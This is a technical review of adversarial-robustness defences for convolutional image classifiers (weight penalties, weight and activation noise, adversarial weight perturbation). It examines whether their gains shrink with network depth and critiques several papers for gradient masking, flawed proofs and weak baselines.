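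The experiment used random noise within each category and didn't search for the changes most likely to cause an error. Liao and colleagues had found that random noise grows much less than adversarial noise inside a deep classifier, and good resistance to one is weak evidence of good resistance to the other. The experiment also included no defence, so it shows diminishing returns only in accuracy under noise, $R(d)$, and can't show whether the gain from a defence shrinks.

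### A claim of larger benefits in deeper networks

*Mitigating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks in Very Deep Networks* (Hassanin, Radwan et al., 2020) made the opposite claim. Its defence sends the output of each convolutional layer through an extra block and joins the results before classification. It also adds a loss that pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. When ordinary ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers were adversarially trained, the deeper networks had higher losses. With the extra blocks, the order reversed and ResNet-50 did best.

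The reported 7.1% advantage of ResNet-50 is a relative increase, from 60.5% to 64.8%, which is a difference of 4.3 percentage points. It also compares defended networks of different depths, so it doesn't measure the gain from the defense at any one depth.

A larger problem is that the baseline almost certainly failed to train properly. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.0% under ten-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.03, while Rice and colleagues obtained about 53% with the much shallower ResNet-18 under a similar attack. The full defence scored 74.5%, but subtracting the baseline's zero from that does not give a meaningful gain.

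The 74.5% is hard to believe without stronger tests. It is higher than the score of the RobustBench leader in April 2026, although that network was tested with the stronger AutoAttack. Hassanin and colleagues used a single gradient step, ten-step PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which lowered the score to 61.3%. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence. Without adversarial training, the defence still scored 38.7% under PGD, compared with 0.01% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Such a large gain from a change of architecture and loss is a reason to suspect gradient masking, though not proof of it. The extra blocks may well have made deep networks easier to train, but the claim that they make defences work better with depth remains untested.

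### A fair test

A fair test would measure the same defence at several depths, with an undefended network at each. Two series of WRNs would help separate depth from size. In the first, the widening factor stays at 10 while depth goes from 16 to 28, 40 and 70 layers, so the networks become larger as well as deeper. The second keeps size roughly constant by making the deeper networks narrower. For example, WRN-16-14, WRN-28-10, WRN-40-8 and WRN-70-6 all have about 34 to 38 million parameters and need similar amounts of computation. All the networks in both series have equal numbers of blocks in their three stages, which keeps placement constant.

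Depth is a likely cause if the gain falls in both series, but network size is more likely if it falls only in the first. The second series alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because a change there might come from the narrower layers.

The experimenter would retune the learning rate, the training schedule and the strength of the defence at every depth, and give the undefended networks as many tuning runs as the defended ones. They would choose the settings and the stopping point on held-out training images, and use the test images only for the final measurement.

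Repeated training runs matter more here than in an ordinary comparison because a change in gain combines four measured accuracies. If each accuracy varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the experimenter trains $n$ networks of each kind, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.23 points, the spread from Gowal and colleagues, one run of each network gives the change in gain a standard error of 0.46 points, so a change of less than about 0.9 points could easily be chance. Five runs of each network reduce this threshold to about 0.4 points. The two series contain seven designs, counting the shared WRN-28-10 once, so training each design five times with the defence and five times without it would require 70 networks, in addition to the tuning.

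AutoAttack is a reasonable starting point, but it can't replace an attack designed for the particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and they concluded that the process can't be automated. In a study of depth, the attacker would also need to adapt the attack to each network, adding steps until robust accuracy stops falling, and doing the same with random draws if the defence is randomised. An image would count as robustly classified only if every attack failed on it.

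## Pushing convolutional weights towards extremes

The defence that Shen and colleagues tested on LeNet changes the training loss so that most convolutional weights end up near zero and a few become large. It needs no adversarial examples during training, so it takes little computation. They later tried a version on a residual network, but it failed, which they attributed to the network's depth.

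Shen and colleagues describe their aim as reducing the uncertainty of the parameters, by which they mean fuzziness, a score that is low for weights near zero, high for middling ones and low again for very large ones. In a Bayesian network, by contrast, training produces a probability distribution for every weight, and the uncertainty is the spread of that distribution. Shen and colleagues' networks have ordinary fixed weights, so a weight of exactly 1 has no spread, though it has the highest possible fuzziness under their 2020 formula.

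### The Min-Max property

The idea came from comparing two LeNets trained on MNIST, one on clean images and the other alternately on clean and adversarial images. After adversarial training, most weights in the first convolutional layer were smaller, while a few were unchanged or larger. Shen and colleagues called this pattern the Min-Max property. They commonly found it in the first layer, including on other datasets, but only sometimes in the second layer.

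They then tried to produce the pattern directly, without adversarial examples, by minimising

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda \|W\|_1 - \mu \|W\|_2^2 .$$

$L$ is the cross-entropy and $W$ contains the convolutional weights. $\|W\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values (the L1 term), and $\|W\|_2^2$ is the sum of their squares (the squared L2 term). The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the strength of each term. If both are 1, every weight $w$ adds a penalty of

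$$|w| - w^2 = |w|(1 - |w|),$$

which is highest at $|w| = 0.5$. The penalty therefore shrinks weights below 0.5 and enlarges those above it. For other constants, the turning point is $\lambda/2\mu$.

Adversarial training produced both the robustness and the pattern in the weights, but this doesn't show that the pattern causes the robustness. Shen and colleagues note that a robust network need not have the Min-Max property.

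Their formula for fuzziness is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\rho_i \ln \rho_i + (1-\rho_i)\ln(1-\rho_i)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{1}{1+|w_i|}.$$

The formula converts each weight to a number $\rho_i$ between 0 and 1, then takes the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $\rho_i$ and averages it over all $N$ weights. The entropy is highest for a fair coin, which corresponds to $|w| = 1$.

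| Weight | Penalty | $\rho$ | Fuzziness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.990 | 0.056 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.637 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 10 | −90 | 0.091 | 0.305 |

Shen and colleagues treat minimising the penalty as equivalent to minimising fuzziness. The two scores push weights in the same direction below 0.5 and above 1, but in opposite directions between those values. For example, increasing a weight from 0.6 to 0.9 lowers the penalty from 0.24 to 0.09 but raises the fuzziness from 0.66 to 0.69.

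### A loss with no minimum

The penalty has no lower limit, although fuzziness can't fall below zero. If one weight grows while the others stay fixed, the cross-entropy can rise at most linearly with that weight, while the penalty falls with its square. A large enough weight can therefore make the total loss arbitrarily low, however badly the network classifies.

Training may still converge to a point where the cross-entropy stops the large weights from growing. Otherwise, their final size depends on when training stops. These experiments use Adam, which changes a weight by roughly the learning rate or less at each step. With the learning rates and training lengths used, a weight pushed constantly in one direction could change by about 9 on MNIST and about 400 on CIFAR-10.

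Shen and colleagues measured the average fuzziness of the first convolutional layer after each kind of training.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4417 | 0.2842 |
| Adversarial | 0.2611 | 0.1594 |
| Min-Max penalty | 0.0053 | 0.0016 |

Adversarial training lowered fuzziness by about 40%, while the penalty lowered it by about 99%. The penalty leaves very few weights in use. Any weight between 0.1 and 10 has a fuzziness of at least 0.30, so an average of 0.0053 means that fewer than 2% of the layer's weights can lie in this range. LeNet's first layer on MNIST usually has six 5 × 5 filters, or 150 weights, so fewer than three of them can lie in this range.

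Even so, the network classified 98.4% of the digits correctly. A filter with one non-zero weight can't detect an edge, because its output is only a shifted and rescaled copy of the image. The second convolutional layer probably detected edges instead. However robust this network is, its first layer is very different from the one that adversarial training produced.

### Why extreme weights might help

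To explain the effect, Shen and colleagues offer a theorem about two models with random weights, each a single linear layer followed by softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities. Model A draws each weight uniformly between 0 and 1. Model B sets each weight to 1 with a small probability $p$ and to 0 otherwise, which stands in for the Min-Max property. According to the theorem, model B's expected loss is no more sensitive than model A's to a change in any input value.

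The gradient of the loss with respect to input value $x_i$ is

$$\sum_j w_{ji}(\sigma_j - y_j),$$

where $\sigma_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The proof replaces each weight by its mean, which is ½ in model A and $p$ in model B, and arrives at

$$p\,\Big|\sum_j(\sigma_j - y_j)\Big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Big|\sum_j(\sigma_j - y_j)\Big| .$$

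The inequality is trivially true because the probabilities and the $y_j$ each sum to 1, making both sides zero. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.7 and the only other class 0.3, the differences are −0.3 and 0.3, which sum to zero.

The proof also treats the predicted probabilities as independent of the weights, although the weights determine them. Even a valid proof would mainly compare small weights with larger ones, because the models have different mean weights.

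Measuring the typical size of the gradient instead of its average avoids the cancellation. If the probabilities are still treated as independent, this size is proportional to the standard deviation of the weights, which is 0.29 in model A and 0.30 in model B with $p = 0.1$. If we give model B the same mean as model A by setting a tenth of its weights to 5 and the rest to 0, its standard deviation rises to 1.5 and its typical gradient becomes about five times as large as model A's. Moving weights to extremes therefore does not reduce sensitivity in general.

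A better argument for sparse filters applies only to the first layer. If every input value can change by up to $\epsilon$, the output of a filter with weights $w_i$ can change by up to $\epsilon\sum|w_i|$. For example, suppose two 5 × 5 filters for colour images each have 75 weights whose squares sum to 1. If the first has a single nonzero weight of 1, its output can change by at most $\epsilon$. If the second has 75 equal weights of 0.115, its output can change by up to 8.7$\epsilon$. Both filters respond equally strongly to inputs whose values vary independently, so the sparse one has a much higher ratio of signal to worst-case perturbation.

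The Min-Max penalty favours such filters because it lowers the sum of absolute values while rewarding a high sum of squares. However, the advantage is smaller in photographs, where neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours. In later layers the perturbation no longer has the same limit at every position, so the calculation doesn't apply there. This would fit the finding that the Min-Max property was common in LeNet's first layer but not in its second. It is also a reason to doubt that penalising every layer of a deep network would help.

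### Results on LeNet

The experiments compared the Min-Max penalty with ordinary training, an L1 penalty alone and an L2 penalty alone. The L2 penalty here has a positive sign, so it shrinks all weights, including large ones. All the networks trained only on clean images. The momentum attack in the table resembles PGD but follows a running average of the gradients instead of the latest gradient.

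| Test | Ordinary | L1 | L2 | Min-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 98.61% | 97.47% | 95.76% | 98.44% |
| MNIST, PGD | 59.28% | 61.98% | 71.30% | 83.69% |
| MNIST, momentum attack | 62.68% | 61.90% | 71.81% | 69.80% |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 63.52% | 55.89% | 65.73% | 56.68% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 16.69% | 29.37% | 34.16% | 37.12% |
| CIFAR-10, momentum attack | 15.83% | 29.18% | 33.82% | 36.33% |

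On CIFAR-10, most of the gain under PGD doesn't require extreme weights. The plain L2 penalty added 17.5 of the 20.4 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. The Min-Max penalty added 3.0 points more than the L2 penalty, but clean accuracy was 9.1 points lower. However, the Min-Max network withstood PGD on about 65% of the images it classified correctly without an attack, compared with 52% for the L2 network. Shen and colleagues conclude that the L1 penalty doesn't help and the L2 penalty helps only a little, which is hard to reconcile with gains of 12.7 and 17.5 points.

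On MNIST, the Min-Max penalty scores 12.4 points higher than the L2 penalty under PGD but 2.0 points lower under the momentum attack. The two attacks are similar, yet the Min-Max network scored 14 points lower under the momentum attack than under PGD, so PGD must have missed many adversarial examples. Gradient masking is a likely reason, since large weights can inflate the class scores. If we use the lower of the two scores for each network, the Min-Max penalty's gain over ordinary training falls from 24.4 points to 10.5.

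The comparison also leaves out the adversarially trained LeNet that inspired the penalty. The paper reports that network's fuzziness but not its accuracy under attack, so readers can't tell how much of its robustness the penalty recovered.

### The size of the perturbations

The stated perturbation limits were 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the CIFAR-10 limit is 7.65/255, close to the usual limit. But Shen and colleagues normalised the images before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and they don't say whether the limits apply before or after this step. They used the attack library advertorch, which can work on either scale because it lets the user set the minimum and maximum input values.

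The standard deviation is 0.31 on MNIST and about 0.20 on CIFAR-10. If the limits were applied to normalised values, they would correspond to 0.092 on MNIST and about 1.5/255 on CIFAR-10 in ordinary pixel values, and the CIFAR-10 test would have used about a fifth of the usual limit.

The results for undefended networks suggest that these smaller limits applied. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary LeNet had a robust accuracy of 26.2% on MNIST under PGD with a limit of 0.1. Shen and colleagues' ordinary LeNet scored 59.3%, which is hard to believe at a limit of 0.3 but less surprising at 0.092. A weaker version of PGD could explain the rest of the difference. Either way, the 37.1% on CIFAR-10 isn't comparable with robust accuracies at 8/255.

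Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced the accuracy of every CIFAR-10 network to 0%, with or without a penalty. The attack uses gradients, although Shen and colleagues suggest that it doesn't and that this is why the Min-Max property offers little protection here. The documentation of CleverHans, another attack library, describes it as an iterative attack that uses Adam, a gradient-based optimizer.

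A simpler explanation is that the attack had no perturbation limit. It searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and its settings in a copy of AdverTorch hosted on Gemfury include no maximum. Any classifier can score zero if the attacker may change the image as much as necessary. Unless Shen and colleagues discarded perturbations above the stated limit, the zeros don't measure robustness at that limit. The average perturbation size would have been more useful.

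On MNIST, the same attack left the ordinary network with 57.0% accuracy and the Min-Max network with 68.9%. An unlimited attack should have brought both close to zero. It probably stopped too early, so the 12-point gain is unreliable too.

### Protecting a single class

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes*, used fuzziness for a narrower purpose. Some classes matter more than others, such as the largest denominations in a system that recognises banknotes, and an attacker will prefer to target those. The follow-up's loss therefore protects one chosen class:

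$$L(f(x), y) + \sum_i f_i(x)\,C(i, y) + \gamma\,\text{Fuzziness}(W).$$

The network gives class $i$ the probability $f_i(x)$, and $C(i, y)$ is the penalty for predicting $i$ when the correct class is $y$. This penalty is 0 for a correct prediction, 10 for an error that involves the protected class, and 1 for any other error. The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the fuzziness term.

Shen and colleagues trained a separate network for each protected class and reported only that class's accuracy. They used LeNet for all ten classes of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 for three of CIFAR-100's hundred classes. The table shows the average accuracy over the protected classes under an attack that is essentially PGD without the random start.

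| Training | MNIST, LeNet | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 21.2% | 0.2% |
| Cost and fuzziness terms | 67.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, cost term only | 78.8% | 46.0% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial, cost and fuzziness terms | 90.0% | 46.1% | 0.9% |

Without adversarial training, the two terms raised accuracy under PGD by 18.7 points on MNIST, 11.1 on CIFAR-10 and zero on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 network was deeper, but MNIST and CIFAR-10 used practically the same LeNet, so depth can't explain the smaller gain on CIFAR-10. The share of errors removed also fell between those two datasets, from 35% to 13%.

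These gains also combine the effects of the cost term and the fuzziness term. Only the comparison between the two adversarially trained networks isolates the fuzziness term. On MNIST, the term added 11 points. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference in the table, and under PGD it lowered the average from 46.3% to 45.1%. So pushing weights to extremes no longer helped once the baseline used adversarial training and the images were photographs, even in a network with only two convolutional layers.

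The follow-up contains some evidence that the weights matter. Shen and colleagues compared adversarial training alone, adversarial training with the cost term, and a third version that added an L2 penalty to the cost term. The network trained with the cost term but no L2 penalty had the most weights near zero, the largest remaining weights and the best protection. The L2 version came second on all three measures, and plain adversarial training came last. This is consistent with extreme weights playing a role, but three networks in the same order are weak evidence. An L2 penalty can also weaken protection by making the network fit its training data less closely. In the 2020 experiments, where the networks trained on clean images, an L2 penalty had improved robust accuracy.

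### ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to the depth of ResNet-18, stating that the fuzziness term can control the weights of shallow networks but may not work in deep ones. The results don't support a conclusion about depth, because every ResNet-18 failed, including the adversarially trained one without the fuzziness term, which averaged about 1% on the protected classes. Huang and colleagues' WRN-34 reached 24.4% on CIFAR-100 with standard adversarial training, under the stronger AutoAttack and averaged over all classes.

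The networks may not have learned to recognise the three classes even without an attack. The follow-up reports no clean accuracy, but one of its attacks is almost harmless because it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. At a limit of 8/255, the longest perturbation allowed is about 55 times shorter than one that changes every value in the image by 8/255. Under this attack, the ordinary LeNet still averaged 61% on CIFAR-10, close to the clean accuracy in the 2020 paper. The ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 2.1% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would score 1%.

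If the limit was the same on both datasets, either training had failed for these classes or there was an error in the test. ResNet-18 could be more sensitive to small perturbations than LeNet, but hardly by enough to lose nearly all its accuracy to one this small. (CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the accuracy for one class should be a whole percentage. Scores such as 0.42% in the paper suggest that it averaged the accuracies of separate batches, which would distort them somewhat.)

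The scores in every column are so close to zero that the gain would be near zero whether or not the defence works in deep networks. Testing ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where ordinary and adversarial training both work well, would have been more informative and would also have kept the dataset fixed while the network changed.

### Why fuzziness did not fall

In the follow-up, Shen and colleagues tracked the fuzziness of each convolutional layer in ResNet-18 during training and found almost the same values with and without the fuzziness term. On LeNet, fuzziness had fallen steadily. The defence therefore didn't change the deep network's weights as intended, and the experiment didn't test whether a deep network with extreme weights would be robust. Shen and colleagues speculate that it would be.

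The term may have had so little effect because fuzziness is an average over all $N$ weights, which makes the push on any single weight proportional to $\gamma/N$. LeNet has between 2,000 and 3,000 convolutional weights on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 has about 11 million, so at the same $\gamma$ the push on each weight in ResNet-18 would be roughly 4,000 times weaker. This is a conjecture, since a larger $\gamma$ or separate averages for each layer would change the figure. If it is right, the cause was the number of weights rather than the number of layers, and a shallow but very wide network would have had the same problem.

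A second weakness comes from the definition of $\rho$. The preprint of the follow-up replaces the 2020 version with

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{|w_i|}}.$$

Under this formula, $\rho$ approaches ½ as a weight approaches zero, although the accompanying text gives the limit as 1. Fuzziness is highest at ½, so a weight of 0.01 has a fuzziness of 0.693, while weights of 1 and 10 have 0.582 and 0.0005. Minimising this score therefore pushes every weight away from zero, which is the opposite of what the Min-Max property requires for most of them.

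The experiments probably used the formula as printed, because Shen and colleagues report that fuzziness began at around 0.7 in their LeNets, which matches the new formula's value for small weights, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The 2020 formula would give only about 0.3 for a typical starting weight of 0.1. This makes it doubtful that the gains in the follow-up came from the Min-Max property, at least in the form found in 2020.

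With the printed formula, the push also gets weaker as weights get smaller, because the slope of the fuzziness near zero is about $-w/4$. Under He initialisation, a typical starting weight is 0.16 in LeNet's first layer on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 in the last stage of ResNet-18, so the push there is weaker by another factor of about eight. The ResNet-18 weights are smaller because of the network's width, since each filter in the last stage takes 512 input channels.

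The two networks also differ in batch normalisation, which a standard ResNet-18 applies after every convolution and LeNet doesn't use. This difference can't directly explain the reported failure, because batch normalisation cancels any uniform rescaling of the weights and so makes fuzziness easier to reduce. Under the printed formula, increasing a weight from 0.1 to 10 lowers its fuzziness from 0.692 to 0.0005. The 2020 penalty has the same flaw, as it would fall without limit while the network kept computing the same function.

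A larger $\gamma$ could therefore make the fuzziness of ResNet-18 look excellent without making the network any more robust. A score that ignores scale would avoid this. One candidate is the ratio

$$\frac{\sum|w_i|}{\sqrt{\sum w_i^2}},$$

calculated separately for each filter. It ranges from 1 for a filter with a single non-zero weight to $\sqrt{n}$ for one with $n$ equal weights, and multiplying the filter by a constant doesn't change it. Training could lower this ratio only by redistributing the weights within a filter, which batch normalisation can't undo.

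## Noise and worst-case changes on convolutional weights

Shen and colleagues tried to control which values the weights end up with. Other defences don't restrict those values but change the weights slightly during training, so that the network learns to withstand attacks even when its weights are altered. The change can be random noise or whichever change raises the loss most. Either way, its effect passes through every later layer, so depth should matter.

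### How weight noise accumulates

Suppose $n$ weights multiply together and each has independent relative noise of 10%. A noisy weight is $w(1 + 0.1z)$, where $z$ has mean 0 and variance 1, so its expected square is $1.01w^2$. These factors multiply, which gives the product a relative variance of

$$1.01^n - 1 .$$

The variance, divided by the square of the product, is 0.02 for 2 weights, 0.40 for 34 and 1.99 for 110, so the standard deviations are 14%, 63% and 141% of the product.

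A convolution sums many such products, which sometimes reduces the relative noise. If 100 equal terms have the same sign, the relative noise falls from 10% to 1%. If the terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, the output shrinks too, so the relative noise stays near 10% and the formula also describes whole layers.

Batch normalisation stops the total variance from growing, but it rescales signal and noise together. The signal would make up 71% of the variance after 34 such layers and only 33% after 110.

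Shortcuts help more because each new residual branch makes up a smaller share of the running sum, so noise grows slowly with depth. For a rough estimate, suppose every branch normalises its input, has two noisy convolutions and adds the same variance to the sum. The noise then reaches about 5% of the signal's variance after 15 blocks (30 layers) and 7% after 54 blocks (108 layers), compared with 35% and 193% in plain stacks of the same depths. The estimate ignores activation functions and any correlation between branches.

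A network has to train with noise to tolerate it. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at test time reduced one network to random guessing. Training with noise restored its clean accuracy. Raising the noise to 0.07 improved robustness but lowered accuracy on clean images.

### Parametric Noise Injection

Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, let training choose how much noise each layer gets. Their method replaces every weight $w_i$ in a layer by

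$$\tilde{w}_i = w_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights and $\alpha$ is a noise scale that the layer learns. (The printed formula for $\sigma$ omits a square.) The network uses random noise at test time as well as during training.

Each $\alpha$ starts at 0.25 and is trained by gradient descent along with the weights. Its gradient is $\sum_i \eta_i\,\partial L/\partial \tilde{w}_i$, so $\alpha$ falls when scaling up the sampled noise would raise the loss. With ordinary training, every $\alpha$ in ResNet-20 fell below 0.01, and robust accuracy was 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore used adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and adversarial images. They also needed the noise while PGD generated the adversarial examples. When they left it out of that step, one layer's $\alpha$ rose to 5.9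 and robust accuracy was 18.1%, compared with 45.9% when they included it.

In the successful run, most of the noise ended up near the input rather than building up evenly through the network. The first five layers had noise scales between 0.05 and 0.77, while none of the other fifteen exceeded 0.033. If deeper networks follow the same pattern, their extra layers would add little noise, but Rakin and colleagues published the scales only for ResNet-20.

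### Learn2Perturb

In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) argued that the noise scales in Parametric Noise Injection still shrink too much. Their method adds noise to the outputs of the convolutions instead of the weights. Each output value has its own scale $\theta$, so a layer with 16 channels of 32 × 32 values has 16,384 scales.

To keep the noise from vanishing, the method adds $-\gamma\sqrt{\theta}/\tau$ to the loss, which rewards larger scales. The reward changes fastest when $\theta$ is small, and it fades during training because $\tau$ grows. After 20 passes through the data without noise, training alternates between updating the weights and updating the scales. The method also uses adversarial training.

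Noise on a filter's weights affects every position in its output channel, whereas independent noise on the outputs at each position partly averages out when the network pools the channel before classification. Averaging over an 8 × 8 grid makes the standard deviation of independent noise eight times smaller.

### Gains by depth and width

Both groups tested residual networks on CIFAR-10 using seven-step PGD with a limit of 8/255. The table gives each defence's gain over adversarial training, in percentage points. The "noise off" column uses the weights from Parametric Noise Injection but removes the noise at test time.

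| Network | Adversarial training | Weight-noise gain | Gain with noise off | Learn2Perturb gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 6.8 | −7.5 | 12.0 |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 1.4 | −6.8 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 7.7 | −1.2 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 6.2 | 1.5 | 14.7 |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 42.0% | 4.7 | −3.6 | 11.3 |
| ResNet-20, 2 times as wide | 43.1% | 3.0 | −4.0 | 11.2 |
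| ResNet-20, 4 times as wide | 46.1% | 3.0 | −2.3 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 43.9% | 5.5 | – | 12.2 |

The gain from weight noise shows no clear trend with depth, but it shrinks with width. The share of errors removed also falls, from 11% in the standard ResNet-20 to 6% in the widest version, so the wider networks' stronger baseline doesn't explain the decline.

Learn2Perturb's gain appears to grow with depth, but some of the data are doubtful. One of its tables lists a robust accuracy of 54.62% for ResNet-32, ResNet-44 and ResNet-56, and the same value for a Bayesian defence on all three networks, which is probably a copying error. Another table lists 54.84% for ResNet-56, the figure behind the 14.7 points above, but there is no second source for the other two networks. As width increases, the gain falls by 2.4 points, and the stronger baseline accounts for a little over half of that fall.

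All the networks in the depth series are small. ResNet-56 has 0.85 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as WRN-34-10.

Switching the noise off gives PGD exact gradients. In six of the seven networks tested this way, the weights trained with noise were less robust than those from ordinary adversarial training. Removing the noise did not break the networks, since clean accuracy rose slightly in every case. Most or all of the apparent gain therefore came from noise at test time, which contributed 14.3 points in ResNet-20 but only 4.7 in ResNet-56. The noise may protect the network, or it may only make the attack less effective.

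### Tests with averaged gradients

Rakin and colleagues argued that random gradients were not the main source of their gain. Their defence showed none of Athalye and colleagues' five warning signs, and it outperformed adversarial training against PGD with up to 100 steps. But their attack used only one noisy gradient per step. Taking more steps doesn't fully replace averaging several gradients at each step, because the step size is fixed and noise in the last few steps can still push the image in the wrong direction.

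ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, succeeded on 58% of 200 images against the network with noise, compared with almost 80% against an adversarially trained network without noise. Noise can disrupt this attack too, because ZOO compares the outputs for slightly different images.

Popovic and colleagues repeated the test with gradients averaged over 25 draws. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without Parametric Noise Injection, and attacked both versions with ten-step PGD and five restarts.

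| Perturbation limit | No noise | Weight noise, ordinary PGD | Weight noise, averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |

Popovic and colleagues tested five versions of the defence, some with noise on the weights and others with noise on the layers' outputs. With averaged gradients, all five were less robust than the baseline at both limits. Averaging turned apparent gains of 4.8 and 9.7 points into losses of 2.7 and 6.4 points. At 4/255, weight noise raised clean accuracy from 78.1% to 82.0%, so it seems to have traded some robustness for clean accuracy.

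Jeddi and colleagues had obtained a more favourable result on CIFAR-10 by averaging over 80 draws. Robust accuracy was 48.7% with weight noise and 53.3% with Learn2Perturb. The paper doesn't name the network used for this test, but if it was ResNet-18, both defences still beat adversarial training, by 4.8 and 9.4 points respectively.

The two tests of weight noise differ in dataset, network, training and attack, so it is unclear why they disagree. ResNet-50 is the deeper network, but that alone doesn't show that depth caused the loss. Neither group tested a series of depths with averaged gradients, so the gains in the depth table remain unconfirmed.

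### Weight-covariance alignment

*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2020) adds noise only once, to the features that enter the final classification layer, so the noise can't build up from layer to layer. The noise on different features can be correlated, and the network learns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ during training.

For two classes and a final layer with weights $w$, the score has noise of variance $w^T\Sigma w$. Eustratiadis and colleagues prove that an attack can raise the probability of an error by at most

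$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2\pi\, w^T\Sigma w}},$$

where $\Delta$ bounds how much the attack can change the score without noise. Their loss rewards a large $w^T\Sigma w$, which aligns the noise with the weights, and training needs only clean images.

This bound doesn't guarantee a useful classifier, because very strong noise would satisfy it by making the network guess, with or without an attack. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 93.3% to 93.2%, so the noise must usually be small compared with the gap between the scores. Depth can also weaken the bound, since $\Delta$ grows if a deeper network amplifies perturbations more.

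Under PGD with a limit of 8/255 and gradients averaged over 50 draws, the defence raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 3.9% to 71.4%. In WRN-34-10, it raised accuracy from about 12% to 73%. The gain in percentage points is smaller in WRN-34-10, but the defence removed almost the same share of errors in both networks, 70% in ResNet-18 and 69% in WRN-34-10. If these results were reliable, they would suggest that the defence works about as well in the larger network.

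There is good reason to doubt these results, because Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 49.0%, while PGD with 100 restarts left it at 71.2%. Athalye and colleagues list a gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one as a warning sign of gradient masking. Eustratiadis and colleagues rejected gradient masking as an explanation by comparing PGD with an attack that changes only a few pixels, but Square Attack is the more relevant comparison.

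Accuracy also barely depends on the perturbation limit. Raising the limit from 1/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy only from 73.2% to 69.7% under PGD and from 51.7% to 48.8% under Square Attack. Square Attack queries the network many times, so some of its successes may come from chance draws of the noise. Either way, 71.4% is not a reliable estimate of robust accuracy. The paper reports only PGD results for WRN-34-10.

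### Training against the worst weight change

Adversarial weight perturbation replaces random noise with the most harmful small change to the weights. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a second maximum to adversarial training:

$$\min_w\; \max_{\|v_l\| \le \gamma\|w_l\|}\; \rho(w + v).$$

Here $\rho$ is the loss on adversarial examples, $v$ is the change to the weights, and the limit applies separately to each layer $l$. With $\gamma = 0.005$, the change to a layer can be at most 0.5% of the size of its weights. The limit is relative because networks that compute the same function can have weights of very different scales. In a ReLU network, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged.

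Each training step first generates adversarial examples as usual. It then shifts the weights once in the direction that raises the loss on the whole batch, scaling the shift back if it exceeds the limit. Next, it computes the gradient at the shifted weights, updates the network and removes the shift. This adds about 8% to the training time. The trained network has fixed weights, so random gradients can't mislead an attacker.

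A random change to the weights does much less harm than an adversarial change of the same size, because most directions in the space of weights hardly affect the loss. In ResNet-18, training with random changes needed $\gamma = 1$ to make the loss as insensitive to weight changes as training with adversarial changes did at $\gamma = 0.005$. Training with random changes hardly improved robustness for $\gamma$ up to 0.3, and reduced it from 0.6 upwards. The scale $\alpha$ in Parametric Noise Injection measures roughly the same thing as $\gamma$, and all but one of ResNet-20's learned scales were below 0.3. This is another reason to think that noise at test time produced most of that defence's apparent gain.

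The table shows what adversarial weight perturbation added to standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| Network and test | Without | With | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20-step PGD, peak | 52.79% | 55.39% | 2.60 |
| ResNet-18, 20-step PGD, end of training | 44.44% | 54.73% | 10.29 |
| WRN-34-10, 20-step PGD, peak | 56.10% | 58.14% | 2.04 |
| WRN-34-10, AutoAttack, peak | 52.60% | 54.04% | 1.44 |

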